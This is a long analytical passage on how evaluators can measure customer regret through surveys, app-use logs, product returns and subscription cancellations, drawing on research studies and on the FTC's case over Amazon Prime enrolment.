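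Cutoffs for regret scores deserve more suspicion. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* (2025) says that there is no standard cutoff, but that researchers commonly count any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as important regret. A patient who answers "agree" to all three favourable statements and "disagree" to both unfavourable ones scores exactly 25. If she is instead neutral about whether her decision was wise, she scores 30, which counts as important regret. Someone who answers "agree" to all five statements is also counted as having important regret. A headline such as "40% of customers regret their plan" could mean very little if it rests on a cutoff like this, so an evaluator should publish the whole distribution of scores.

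Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, tested the scale outside medicine on the everyday decisions of 2,534 Italian students and found it internally consistent. They also found that people who favoured a rational style of deciding had higher regret scores. The scale may therefore partly measure how a person generally looks back on decisions, which is a reason to compare similar customers.

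The usual check on the Decision Regret Scale is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to its five statements move together and is at most 1. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, found an alpha of 0.74 among 704 patients. They also measured how well scores agreed when people answered twice, which the original validation had not done, and got an acceptable 0.71. But the scale can fail in a new group. In *Decision-Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* (2026), a Chinese version had an alpha of 0.401, down from 0.826 in earlier use. At that level it is doubtful that the five answers measure one thing, so a shop that borrows the scale should check alpha on its own customers' answers.

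A single question is noisier than the five-statement scale. If all five statements were equally good, an alpha of 0.74 would imply a reliability of only about 0.36 for any one of them. Guo and colleagues knew of the scale but chose a single statement because their participants rated about 33 app sessions a day. With five statements, they would have had to give more than 160 answers every evening, and they would soon have stopped reading the statements.

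Random noise in single answers averages out over many sessions, so one question is a sensible choice for frequent, trivial events. Users' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked does not average out, so an evaluator can ask a random half of them whether they are glad about the session rather than whether they regret it. The five-item scale suits one-off decisions with lasting consequences, such as choosing an insurance plan or a year's subscription, and any case where the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about an individual customer.

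### Linking answers to what was on the screen

An answer about a session is hard to use unless the evaluator knows what happened in it. Cho and colleagues found that in 60% of the sessions with some regret, participants regretted only part of the session. Someone on Instagram might message a friend and be happy she did, then spend ten minutes on suggested posts and regret it. An app-level log would record both activities only as Instagram use.

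Cho and colleagues solved this by reading the layout of each screen through Android's accessibility tools, which let them distinguish 43 features across the four apps. The method stores no readable content, but somebody has to define every feature by hand and redo the work when an app changes. *Before You Scroll Again* recorded only which app was open, which is better for privacy but doesn't show what people were looking at.

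Guo and colleagues used screenshots, which work for any app. GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, described each screenshot. It then sorted the description into one of seven activities, using descriptions of up to four preceding screenshots as context. The activities included messaging, searching, reading comments and viewing recommended content.

To check the model, two researchers coded 500 screenshots themselves and settled their disagreements. They found that on X the recommended feed and the feed of followed accounts often looked identical, so they dropped X. For the other five apps, the model agreed with the researchers on 79.5% of screenshots. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

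κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The model's reported kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the two researchers working separately on the same apps. With observed agreement of 79.5%, a kappa of 0.74 implies chance agreement of about 22%, since (0.795 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.74. The model was good at spotting comments and fairly good at spotting recommended content, where it found 87% of the true cases and 79% of its labels were right. It was poor at recognising posts friends had shared, but these made up only about 1% of the test set.

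The final data covered 34,313 screenshots from 664 sessions, or about 50 hours of use. Participants could delete any session before uploading it, and one candidate withdrew over privacy before the study began. An evaluator who collects screenshots should expect similar gaps, probably in the sessions people find most embarrassing.

### Which parts of an app people regret

Guo and colleagues labelled each social media session by its most common activity. Participants regretted recommended content most, and messaging and searching least. Regret was clearly higher for recommended content than for followed accounts, searching or messaging, but not clearly higher than for comments.

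Regret also varied with the reason for opening the app. Across all phone use, participants most regretted sessions they had begun with no specific goal, followed by those they had begun in order to browse social media. One participant said she rarely regretted using Facebook to take a break, but did regret using it to put something off.

Activity, intention and session length predicted regret in a model that also included the app, but the app was not a clear predictor (p = 0.058). This fits with the poor agreement between studies on how apps rank. YouTube had the highest average regret of any app in *Before You Scroll Again*, while Cho and colleagues' participants regretted it about half as often as Instagram. An evaluator who hears that people regret using an app should ask what they were doing in it.

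The earlier study by Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern across features. People regretted passive viewing more than chatting, searching or posting. Presentation also mattered when the content was similar. Instagram's stories and main feed both showed posts from accounts a person followed, but people regretted stories more often. Stories disappear after 24 hours, and participants described tapping through them to avoid missing any, sometimes without really looking.

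The largest contrast in KakaoTalk was between its news feed and its chats. Cho and colleagues say that people were 2.83 times more likely to regret using the news feed. But other features in the same analysis have negative values, and a multiple cannot be negative, so 2.83 is probably a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. That would make the odds of regret about 17 times higher for the news feed.

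In interviews, participants blamed particular layouts, which designers can change. Instagram, for example, put its search box on the same page as its suggested posts, and one participant described going there to search for something and tapping on a catchy post first.

However, none of the three studies randomly assigned people to different designs. People who are tired or avoiding work may be drawn to recommended videos and might regret whatever they did next, in which case removing the recommendations would help them less than we would expect from the figures. Only a randomised test can show whether this is the case. The studies are also small, with 67 participants in total, most of them young and all willing to let researchers log their phone use for a week.

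### The gap between intended and actual use

The intention-use gap is the difference between how a person meant to use a service and how they used it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested, based on their model of scrolling, that this gap could reveal how often people keep scrolling without deciding to. *Before You Scroll Again* measured it by asking people after each session to rate whether they had spent less or more time than they intended, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more).

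| Factors in the model | Intention-use gap | Session length |
|---|---|---|
| Session length only | – | 0.36 |
| Gap only | 0.76 | – |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The figures show the difference in regret, in points on the seven-point scale, that went with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the gap or in length. One standard deviation in the gap is 1.37 steps, so each step towards "much more than intended" went with about half a point more regret. One standard deviation in length is 13.4 minutes, and a session that much longer went with about a third of a point more regret, or half that when comparing sessions with the same gap.

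Length still matters, because the gap between what people intended and what they did is partly a result of staying longer. If autoplay turns an intended five minutes into thirty, it increases both the length and the gap, so an analysis that holds the gap constant misses some of the harm. Even so, the figures suggest that a long planned session is much less of a problem than an equally long unplanned one. A time limit treats the two alike, and participants complained about this when they explained why they ignored such limits.

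A more serious worry is that people reported the gap and the regret in the same survey, after the session. Someone annoyed with herself may well decide that she had only meant to look for a minute. This would produce a strong correlation between the two even if her annoyance had another cause.

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people why they were opening an app before they used it. In sessions where people meant to communicate, only 37% of screenshots showed any messaging, and most of the others showed feeds, comments or shared posts. Yet leaving messaging made little difference to regret. Regret averaged 2.87 in the 46 sessions that stayed with messaging and 3.02 in the 90 that did not, compared with 3.95 when people had set out to browse social media. *Before You Scroll Again* cites this study as showing that regret is highest when people depart from their goal, but the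 study's figures contradict this.

So the gap looks strong when people report it afterwards and weak when researchers reconstruct it from an earlier statement. This doesn't prove that the stronger result is illusory, because one study measured time and the other measured activity. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who did send their message may have felt satisfied enough not to mind some browsing.

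Their measure of drift is also rough. A single screenshot of anything other than messaging put a session in the drifting group. In the check against human coders, the model recognised 15 of 16 messaging screenshots. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would misread at least one of the 12 screenshots in more than half of one-minute sessions spent entirely on messaging. So many of the 90 "drifting" sessions may have involved no drift, which would make the difference in regret look smaller than it is.

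An evaluator can do better than either study by asking a random sample of users, as they open the app, how many minutes they plan to stay, and comparing their answers with the logged time. Regret cannot bias this gap, which is the quantity that Kleinberg and colleagues' model requires. Stating a plan may make people stick to it, so the evaluator should ask some users only about regret.

In interviews with 16 of the participants in *Before You Scroll Again*, several said they most regretted sessions in which they were avoiding a task, and that they felt this regret from the start. Someone avoiding an essay might have found another distraction if she couldn't use the app. Her process regret is sincere, but the app's design may have had little to do with it. The logs support this account only weakly. Regret was 0.18 points higher after people had been using a work or study app, but the interval,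 from −0.09 to 0.42, includes zero.

### Predicting regret in advance

If a phone could predict that its owner would regret a session, it could remind her of her plans before she started. *Before You Scroll Again* describes a model trained to predict which sessions a participant would rate above her own median for regret, using only data from before she opened the app. The paper measures the model's success by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen regretted session a higher risk than a randomly chosen other session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

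| Data | People the model had trained on | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Phone logs | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Phone logs and smartwatch | 0.74 | 0.56 |

For new users, the model is barely better than chance. For people it already has data on, it does moderately well on average, but it reached 0.70, the level the study treats as good enough to use, for only 5 of the 19 people with smartwatch data. Overall, the smartwatch data barely improved the model's performance.

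Even the figure of 0.74 may be optimistic. The researchers randomly split each person's sessions into training and test sets, so sessions from the same day often ended up in both. The most useful predictor was the previous day's screen time, which is the same for every session on a given day. The model could therefore learn that a person regretted many sessions on a particular Tuesday and use this to predict regret for other sessions that day. A real app would have only earlier days to learn from. It would also lack the strongest correlate of regret, the intention-use gap, because that gap can't be measured before a session starts.

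### Regrets that people volunteer or imagine

Collecting regrets that people volunteer or imagine takes less work than sampling real events. In *I Wish I Had*, Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) told 67 people to imagine that they had just spent a certain time on their phones and regretted it, and then asked why. They had already screened out 18 people who said they had never regretted using their phones. The answers show what people would rather have done, which was more often leisure than work. They can't show how common regret is, because all the participants were told to imagine feeling it.

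Many participants objected that they would not regret a short session, and Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner concluded that regret usually begins at around ten minutes. But three-quarters of the sessions sampled in *Before You Scroll Again* lasted no more than 5.2 minutes, which leaves at most about 360 longer ones. Participants' regret was higher than usual for them in 495 sessions, so at least about 135 of those lasted 5.2 minutes or less. When people imagine a typical session, they may not think of the quick look at Instagram that they had meant to avoid.

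The best-known collection of volunteered reports is Mozilla's YouTube Regrets (2021). Volunteers used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching. Such reports are good for finding kinds of harm that a study of 20 people would probably miss, and a single well-documented report can show that a system recommended a particular video to somebody.

Percentages of reports are much harder to interpret. Suppose volunteers report 100 videos, of which 70 came from recommendations and 30 from searches. If they watched 7,000 recommended videos and 3,000 from searches, they reported 1% of each, and recommendations are no worse than searches. If they watched 5,000 of each, they reported 1.4% of the recommended videos and 0.6% of the others. Recommendations make up 70% of the reports in both cases, so researchers need to know how many videos of each kind the volunteers watched to tell whether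 recommendations lead to more regret.

A full viewing log would supply that count but would not show which regrets went unreported. People may be more willing to report a video YouTube recommended than one they searched for. If they regret 2% of each kind but report half of the recommended videos they regret and a quarter of the searched-for ones, recommendations will look twice as bad. Asking the same volunteers about a few randomly chosen videos from their viewing history would remove this problem. But these volunteers chose to install a tool for reporting regret, so their answers might not hold for other viewers.

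## Reading product returns

Returning a product takes more effort than answering a survey, so few people do it on a whim or to please a researcher. Shops also record returns routinely. In 2023, about 14.5% of retail sales in the United States and 17.6% of online sales ended in a return, according to industry figures quoted in *Optimal Refund Mechanism with Consumer Learning* (Lyu, 2024). But returns are an imperfect measure of regret, because many buyers keep things they regret buying and many returns happen for other reasons.

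### Which regrets lead to a return

A buyer returns an item if it turns out to be worth less to her than she would gain by sending it back:

v < F − h.

Here v is what the item is worth to her in money once she has seen it, F is the refund, and h is the hassle cost.

Suppose 100 buyers pay $40 for the same lamp, which is fully refundable. When it arrives, 10 of them find it worth $20, 15 find it worth $38, and 75 find it worth more than $50. So 25 buyers would rather have their $40 back. How many return the lamp depends on the hassle cost:

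| Hassle cost | Buyers who would rather have their $40 | Returns | Total loss to those buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25 | 25 | $0 |
| $5 | 25 | 10 | 10 × $5 + 15 × $2 = $80 |
| $25 | 25 | 0 | 10 × $20 + 15 × $2 = $230 |

The return rate measures only regret large enough to be worth acting on. If the shop moves from the second row to the third, for example by hiding its returns form, returns fall from 10% to zero while the buyers' losses nearly triple. With a hassle cost of $5, a checkout that adds an unwanted $4 item to a million baskets will produce no returns.

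The rule also implies that a discount reduces returns even if nobody likes the item better. If the lamp had cost $35, the 15 buyers who found it worth $38 would have been glad to keep it. Cakmak's *Optimal Pricing and Product Returns* aims in part to test whether higher prices cause more returns in the clothing industry.

Some customers find returns more trouble than others do, so a customer who never returns anything may love everything she buys or may just find returns too much trouble. In *The Option Value of Returns*, Anderson, Hansen and Simester (2009) built a statistical model around the return rule to distinguish the two. They found that data from a single product category were not enough, because customers who find returns very troublesome have much the same pattern of orders and returns as customers who have little uncertainty about fit. So they followed the same customers across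 three categories and assumed that each person found returns equally troublesome in all of them. A customer who returns shoes but never shirts is evidently able to manage a return, so she probably likes her shirts.

Their estimates also weakly suggest that people in richer areas find returning products less of a hassle. If so, a shop that uses its return rate to measure regret will detect a larger share of the regrets of its better-off customers.

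### Returns that buyers planned or expected

Suppose 100 customers each order a pair of jeans in three sizes and keep the pair that fits. The shop gets back 200 of the 300 pairs, a return rate of 67%, even though every customer got the jeans she wanted. *SizeFlags* (Nestler, Karessli and colleagues, 2021), a study from the fashion retailer Zalando, calls orders like these "selection orders".

Other shoppers buy a single item to find out whether they like it. Suppose a shopper expects a pair of shoes to be worth V more to her than their price, or less if V is negative, and her uncertainty about this follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the model that Anderson and colleagues use, her expected gain from ordering is

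G = (V + h) Φ((V + h)/σ) + σ φ((V + h)/σ) − h,

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ its density. Say she thinks the shoes are probably worth $5 less than they cost, so V = −$5, but with σ = $20 they could easily turn out much better. Returning them would cost her $5 in hassle. Then V + h is zero, and

G = $20 × 0.399 − $5 ≈ $3.

She should order the shoes, even though she would be right to refuse them if the sale were final. She has a 50% chance of sending them back, so if a thousand shoppers like her order the shoes, about 500 will return them, and none of the thousand will have made a mistake by ordering.

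With some products, learning takes weeks. In the model that Lyu studies, a product either suits the buyer or is worth nothing to him. If it suits him, he will notice at some unpredictable moment. If it doesn't, nothing happens, and his confidence gradually declines until he gives up and asks for a refund. Suppose he is 60% sure that a mattress will suit him and gives up when his confidence falls to 20%. Each buyer's confidence ends at either 100% or 20%, and if their initial confidence was justified it must still average 60%, so half the buyers keep the mattress and half return it:

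(1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 50%.

One in five of the returned mattresses would have suited its buyer after a longer trial. Returning a mattress in this case shows that the buyer stopped expecting to like it, which isn't quite the same as disliking it.

Lyu proves that a seller who wants the most revenue should either charge a high price and offer free returns, or allow no returns and charge a price low enough that people buy at once. Under the second policy the return rate is zero, but four in ten of these buyers would own a mattress that is worthless to them. The low price compensates them in advance for that risk. In the model, this policy also gives buyer and seller a larger combined benefit, because nobody spends effort testing the product or returns one that would have suited them.

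Finally, some customers abuse return policies. Someone who wears a dress to a wedding and returns it on Monday doesn't regret buying it, because she never meant to keep it. Anderson and colleagues assume that nobody in their data did this, but they mention that the American chain Filene's Basement banned two sisters from all 21 of its stores in 2003 for returning too much. They also note that many catalogue companies stop mailing customers who return a high proportion of their orders. Both practices lower a shop's return rate without improving anything for the remaining customers.

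### What the right to return is worth

Anderson and colleagues applied their model to ten and a half years of orders by 987 customers of a mail-order clothing company. Customers could return any item at any time, either free at one of the company's stores or by mail for a small postage fee.

| | Women's tops | Men's tops | Women's footwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $25 | $29 | $51 |
| Share of orders returned | 23% | 14% | 29% |
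| Uncertainty about fit (women's tops = 1) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Value of the right to return, per purchase | $5.00 | $3.19 | $15.81 |
| Extra purchases kept because returns were possible | 16% | 9% | 53% |

Of the three categories, footwear had the highest return rate, and customers also gained most from being able to return it. An evaluator would have no good grounds to conclude from the return rates that the shoe pages served customers worst, because shoes are hard to judge from a picture.

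The dollar values are less certain than they look, because the company made no major change to its return policy during the period and nobody observed what customers would do without the right to return. The estimates of that behavior come from a model of their orders, and the conversion to dollars is based on their response to discounts. The sample included only customers who had bought from more than one category, so they were fairly loyal.

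*How much do online consumers really value free product returns?*, a study of eBay, gives reason to think such values may not carry over to other shops. It found that a full refund may be worth less to buyers than one might expect, that its value varies widely with their experience of buying online, and that a non-refundable charge for the original delivery quickly reduces that value. Under the return rule, such a charge lowers F relative to what the buyer paid. If she pays $40 plus $6 for delivery and can get only the $40 back, she will keep an item worth $41 to her, even with no hassle cost, though she would rather not have bought it.

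Anderson and colleagues also simulated how profits would change if the company made returns more or less costly for customers. For women's tops, the existing policy was close to the most profitable. For men's tops, their estimates taken literally implied that the company should stop accepting returns, although this depended on their assumption that each return cost the company 35% of its profit margin on the item. If a retailer did this, its return rate for men's tops would drop to zero and its profits would rise, but its customers would lose a right worth about $3 per purchase. Someone who knew only the return rate might wrongly conclude that customers had become happier.

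### Coats ordered on cold days

Some returns do point to a poor decision, and Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, found a way to detect them without surveying customers. They checked whether the temperature on the day of the order predicted which items were returned, using about two million catalogue orders of cold-weather clothing. When the order day was 30°F colder, the probability of a return was 3.95 percent higher. That is presumably a relative increase, which would raise a return rate of 15% to about 15.6%. If it means percentage points, the rate would rise to about 19%.

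One freezing day is weak evidence of how useful a coat will be over the next few winters. If anything, ordering on a cold day should make returns rarer, because cold days tend to cluster and the coat may well arrive while it is still cold. Conlin and colleagues attribute the result to projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes.

Bushong (2025), in *Projection Bias*, a set of lecture slides, shows how this leads to returns. Suppose a coat will be useful on T days. It is worth u₁ to the shopper today and ū on an average day. The most she is willing to pay is

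u₁ + (T − 1)[ū + α(u₁ − ū)],

where α measures the bias. At α = 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and at α = 1 she expects every day to feel like today. Take a coat that is useful on 50 days and worth $2 on an average day but $4 on a freezing one. On a freezing day its true value to her is $4 + 49 × $2 = $102. With α = 0.5, which is about what Conlin and colleagues estimated, she would pay up to $4 + 49 × $3 = $151, so she orders it for $120. If it arrives on an average day, she values it at $100 and sends it back, provided that the hassle costs her less than $20.

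Another possible explanation is that a cold morning brings in people who hardly need a coat and wouldn't otherwise have opened the catalogue. They would be the most likely to return a coat even if they predicted their own tastes perfectly. Comparing cold-day and mild-day orders by the same customer would rule out lasting differences between customers, but a customer's need for a coat may also vary from year to year.

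Evidence from markets where returns are harder makes projection bias more plausible. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* analysed more than forty million vehicle transactions and found that the choice of a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly influenced advance ticket purchases for an outdoor cinema, even though it made no difference to the later visit. A seller of goods that are hard to return, such as convertibles, could therefore exploit its customers' moods for years without seeing it in its returns.

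An evaluator can use the same idea to test a design feature that affects the buyer when she orders but doesn't affect how useful the item will be, such as a countdown clock on the product page. If buyers return an item more often when they ordered it under the clock than when they ordered it at the same price without one, the clock may be rushing people into purchases they don't stand by. As with the cold mornings, the clock may instead be attracting people who were less sure to begin with, so the evaluator should also ask a sample of these buyers whether they felt rushed.

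### Using return reasons to change a shop

When customers return an item, many shops ask them why. Zalando used the answers to build SizeFlags, a system that warns shoppers when a garment or shoe runs small or large. The advice depends only on the item, so the system doesn't need the shopper's measurements.

Suppose that customers have ordered an item n times and returned it k times as too small. SizeFlags compares k/n with the average rate π for that type of item and with σ, which here is the standard deviation of the rate across items. The original version, which Nestler and colleagues launched in 2017, raised a flag if two conditions held:

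k/n ≥ π + σ

−log p(k | n, π) ≥ θ.

The left-hand side of the second condition is a score that is high when k returns out of n orders would be very surprising for a normal item. In it, p is the binomial probability of exactly k returns. Suppose π is 10%, σ is 5% and the threshold θ is 15. An item with 3 returns from 10 orders meets the first condition but scores only 2.9, because that could easily happen by chance. An item with 60 returns from 200 orders has the same return rate but scores about 33.5, so the system flags it.

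Fashion items may sell out before enough returns arrive, so the later versions also use information from before the first sale. They start with a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate, and set its two parameters, α and β, for each item. (This α is unrelated to projection bias.) The score becomes the negative logarithm of the updated distribution's density at π. For most items, the starting information comes from a neural network that looks for signs of bad fit in the product photos, and for fewer than 1% it comes from fashion models who try them on. With 18 returns from 60 orders, the score is about 7.3 if nothing is known beforehand (α = β = 1). If the fashion models found a definite problem and the system sets α = 8, the strongest value in one of the paper's examples, the score is about 15.8, enough to flag the item.

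Nestler and colleagues tested the original version on Zalando's customers in 2017 by randomly choosing which shoppers saw the advice.

| Test | Customers per group | Fall in the rate of size-related returns |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 720,000 | 3.8% |
| Clothing, "too small" advice | Over 180,000 | 4.3% |
| Clothing, "too big" advice | Over 180,000 | 6.6% |

These are relative reductions. In later data, customers returned about 16% of flagged shoes because of size, so a 3.8% reduction would prevent about six returns per thousand orders. That is well worth having for a large retailer, but most people who received badly fitting shoes before would still receive them.

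In the shoe test, the advice also increased orders for several sizes of the same item, by 11.1% after "too small" advice and by 19.0% after "too big" advice. Apparently some shoppers ordered extra sizes in case one didn't fit. Each of these orders results in at least one returned pair, and the shopper may give another reason for the return, such as "didn't like it". The total return rate may therefore have fallen less than the size-related rate. The published results cover only size-related returns.

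Zalando had also tested another system, which recommended a particular size to each customer based on her past orders. Compared with no advice, it increased both the share of visits that ended in a purchase and revenue per visit by 2.1%, but reduced size-related returns by less than 0.5%, which could have been chance. Judged by sales alone, it would have looked like a success. But the two systems were never compared in the same test, and the personal recommendations didn't noticeably harm anyone. They may have given hesitant shoppers the confidence to buy clothes that they then kept at the usual rate.

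After 2017, Nestler and colleagues mostly stopped withholding advice from a control group. Instead they compared each flagged item's returns in the six weeks before and after the flag with those of ten similar, never-flagged items. By this method, size-related returns fell by 5.65% for shoes and 5.01% for clothing between March 2019 and February 2020. Part of that fall would probably have happened without the flags, because SizeFlags picks items with unusually high return rates, and some of those rates were high by chance and would tend to come down anyway. The comparison items weren't picked this way, so they don't correct for the problem. The 2017 experiments don't have this problem and are the better evidence.

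### What to log

A shop that wants to learn about regret from its returns should keep four records for each one.

| Record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Stated reason, with options such as "too small", "I only meant to keep one" and "I didn't know I had ordered this" | Poor fit, planned returns and sales the customer never wanted |
| Days between delivery and return | A parcel the buyer didn't want to open and a product she tried for weeks |
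| Items ordered together, and any later order for another size | Regret about buying jeans at all and the search for the right pair |
| Policy in force, including the deadline, the refund, the postage and any special terms for that customer | A change in regret and a change in F or h |

The reason a customer gives for a return is the most direct evidence but also the noisiest, since customers in a hurry may choose whatever is at the top of the list. The shop should therefore vary the order of the options and include "other". Some customers order several sizes intending to keep only one, so the shop can count decisions instead of items. A customer who orders jeans in three sizes and keeps one pair then counts as making one purchase and no returns. If she returns all three and orders a fourth size, she still wanted the jeans.

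Analysts need to record the return policy for every order because it can differ even within one shop. Anderson and colleagues mention that Macy's waived return postage for its elite and platinum cardholders, while Sears had stricter rules for electronics and mattresses than for other goods. A higher return rate among these Macy's cardholders could just mean that they didn't have to pay return postage.

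None of these records shows how many people regretted a purchase but kept the item. To estimate that number, the shop could offer a random group of customers free collection from home and compare their return rate with everyone else's. It should make the offer only after delivery, because customers who knew about it beforehand would order more things they were unsure of. In the lamp example, removing $5 worth of hassle would raise returns from 10 to 25. The 15 extra returns would come from buyers who had been keeping a $40 lamp that was worth $38 to them.

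## Reading cancelled subscriptions, unused services and withdrawn consent

A low cancellation rate does not by itself show that subscribers are content. Unlike someone who buys a lamp, a subscriber pays again every month, which gives her a reason to cancel a service she dislikes. But a subscription renews when people do nothing, and they do nothing for different reasons. Some like the service, some have forgotten it or never knew they had joined, and others tried to cancel and gave up.

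Suppose three services each lose 2% of their subscribers a month, one for each of these reasons. Other records can tell them apart.

| Record | People are satisfied | People have forgotten | People are stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after sign-up | Usually regular | Little or none | Often falls before they try to leave |
| When the payment card expires | Most enter the new card | Many let the service lapse | Many let the service lapse |
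| Cancellations begun but not finished | Few | Few | Many |
| Complaints | Few | "What is this charge?" | "I can't cancel" |

Most real services have subscribers of all three kinds, and the evaluator wants to know roughly how many there are of each.

### What happens when a payment card expires

When a bank replaces a card, the customer typically has to give the new details to every service she subscribes to. If she does nothing, her subscriptions lapse instead of renewing. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these card replacements to study ten large US subscription services in fields such as entertainment, security and newspapers. Using data from a payment card network, they followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

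On average, 2% of a service's original subscribers left in an ordinary month, but 8% left in each of the two months around a card replacement. Out of every 100 people who had signed up, about 16 left in those two months, instead of the usual 4 or so. The extra 12 had been paying for a service that they did not renew once renewing required them to act.

Einav and colleagues checked whether these people had simply stopped using the card by looking at other purchases on the same accounts. The number of grocery purchases was the same in the months before and after a replacement, and petrol purchases fell by only 0.18%. However, the data could not link two accounts belonging to the same person, so anyone who moved a subscription to a different card at that point would look like someone who had cancelled. A Danish government study that they cite is consistent with their main result. It found that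 subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel if their payment was rejected.

Einav and colleagues offer two explanations for why people stay until the card expires, and fit a separate model to each. In the inattention model, v is what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month minus its price. It drifts over time:

v(t) = ρ v(t − 1) + ε(t),

where ρ determines how lasting her tastes are and ε is a random shock. A fully attentive subscriber would cancel as soon as v fell below zero. In the model she thinks about the subscription in only a fraction λ of months, except when her card is replaced, when she always does. If v falls below zero and stays there, she makes on average

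(1 − λ)/λ

unwanted payments before she notices. The average estimate of λ across the ten services was 0.18, which implies between four and five unwanted payments. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, λ was 0.045, and the same formula gives 21.

In the other model, subscribers are fully attentive every month but look only one month ahead, and they find it some trouble to cancel or to enter a new card. Suppose a service costs $15 a month and either task is as bad as losing $10. Someone who values the service at $8 a month keeps it, because cancelling would be worse than losing $7 that month, but she lets it lapse when her card expires. Someone who values it at $20 also lets it lapse then, because a $5 gain isn't worth the trouble of entering a new card. A lapse when a card expires can therefore end a subscription that the person wanted as well as one she didn't.

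| | Inattention | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from people staying too long, average | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14% to 230% | 17% to 259% |
| Reduction in that extra revenue if people had to choose every six months | 45% | 48% |

In all the models, the extra revenue from inattention is large and varies widely between services. At the service where inattention mattered most, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months but would have lasted 3.9 if everyone had paid attention. At the one where it mattered least, the figures were 23.8 and 20.4 months. Either kind of service could have a 2% cancellation rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how much inattention prolongs subscriptions.

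The card data cannot show which explanation is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial. It includes a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their subscription spending, and the average respondent spent more than three times her first guess. Some of their estimates of the cost of acting also look implausibly large. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but that how bad this is depends on why they stay.

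People may partly foresee their own inertia. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically than when it ended by default. Their own revenue estimates hold the group of subscribers fixed, so they don't account for people who stayed away because they expected to forget to cancel.

A company can run the same comparison on its own records, as long as it doesn't receive new card details automatically. It should also count how many lapsed subscribers return. In the card data, about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months returned during the study. If people return much more often after a card expiry than after an ordinary cancellation, many of the lapses after card expiry were probably accidental.

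### Joining Amazon Prime without knowing it

Subscribers can only forget a subscription they once knew about. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent. Prime offers fast delivery, streaming and other services for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes several screens on the way to the checkout.

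| Screen | What enrolled the customer | Where the price was |
|---|---|---|
| A page that interrupted the checkout | A large orange button such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" | In small print at the bottom |
| Delivery options | A preselected option for free same-day delivery with a trial of Prime | On a later page |
| Single-page checkout | A free delivery option or a button offering a free trial | On the next page, after the customer had chosen |

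In 2018, a customer had to click a less conspicuous link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" to decline Prime on the first of these screens. Clicking the orange button enrolled her even if she then abandoned her basket. The order total on the last page left out the price of Prime because the first charge came only after a 30-day trial, so someone who checked the total before paying would have seen nothing wrong.

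The most useful part of the complaint for an evaluator is what Amazon had measured. According to the FTC, an Amazon survey in early 2019 asked people why they were cancelling Prime, and some said they had never intended to join. In September 2020 the company estimated how many current subscribers did not know they had subscribed. The public version of the complaint redacts the figures from both the survey and the estimate. A 2019 internal memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a customer problem.

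Amazon needed both measurements because they cover different people. A survey of people who are cancelling reaches only those who have discovered the subscription. Suppose 1,000 people join by accident, 300 notice within a year and cancel, and 200 other people cancel because they have lost interest. The survey would show that 60% of cancellations were accidental sign-ups, but it would miss the other 700 accidental subscribers. To find them, the company has to ask current subscribers whether they have the service before asking whether they like it.

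The FTC alleged that executives responded to this evidence by protecting subscriber numbers. At a meeting in June 2019, one of them allegedly told staff not to address unintended enrolment unless they could do it without losing subscribers. In December 2020, executives allegedly reversed changes that would have helped prevent it. FTC staff also quoted a draft memo that rejected "clarifying" the enrolment process because it would be a "shock" to the business. Amazon judged the Prime organisation by how many subscribers it had. If the FTC's account is right, measuring accidental sign-ups did not change that target, so a lack of regret data was not the problem.

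These are allegations, and no jury ruled on them. On 17 September 2025 the judge found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* reports that he left other disputed facts to a jury. The parties settled eight days later, a few days into the trial. Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, and to change its screens. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) states that the company neither admits nor denies the allegations, apart from a few specified points. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* quotes an Amazon spokesman as saying that the company and its executives "have always followed the law".

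The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, including people who joined deliberately but had trouble leaving.

### Using low use to decide who gets a refund

The settlement relied on Amazon's existing records of how many Prime benefits each person had used in a year, because nobody could interview 35 million people about what they had meant to do at a checkout up to six years earlier.

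| Round of refunds | Most benefits used in a 12-month period | What the customer had to do | Maximum refund |
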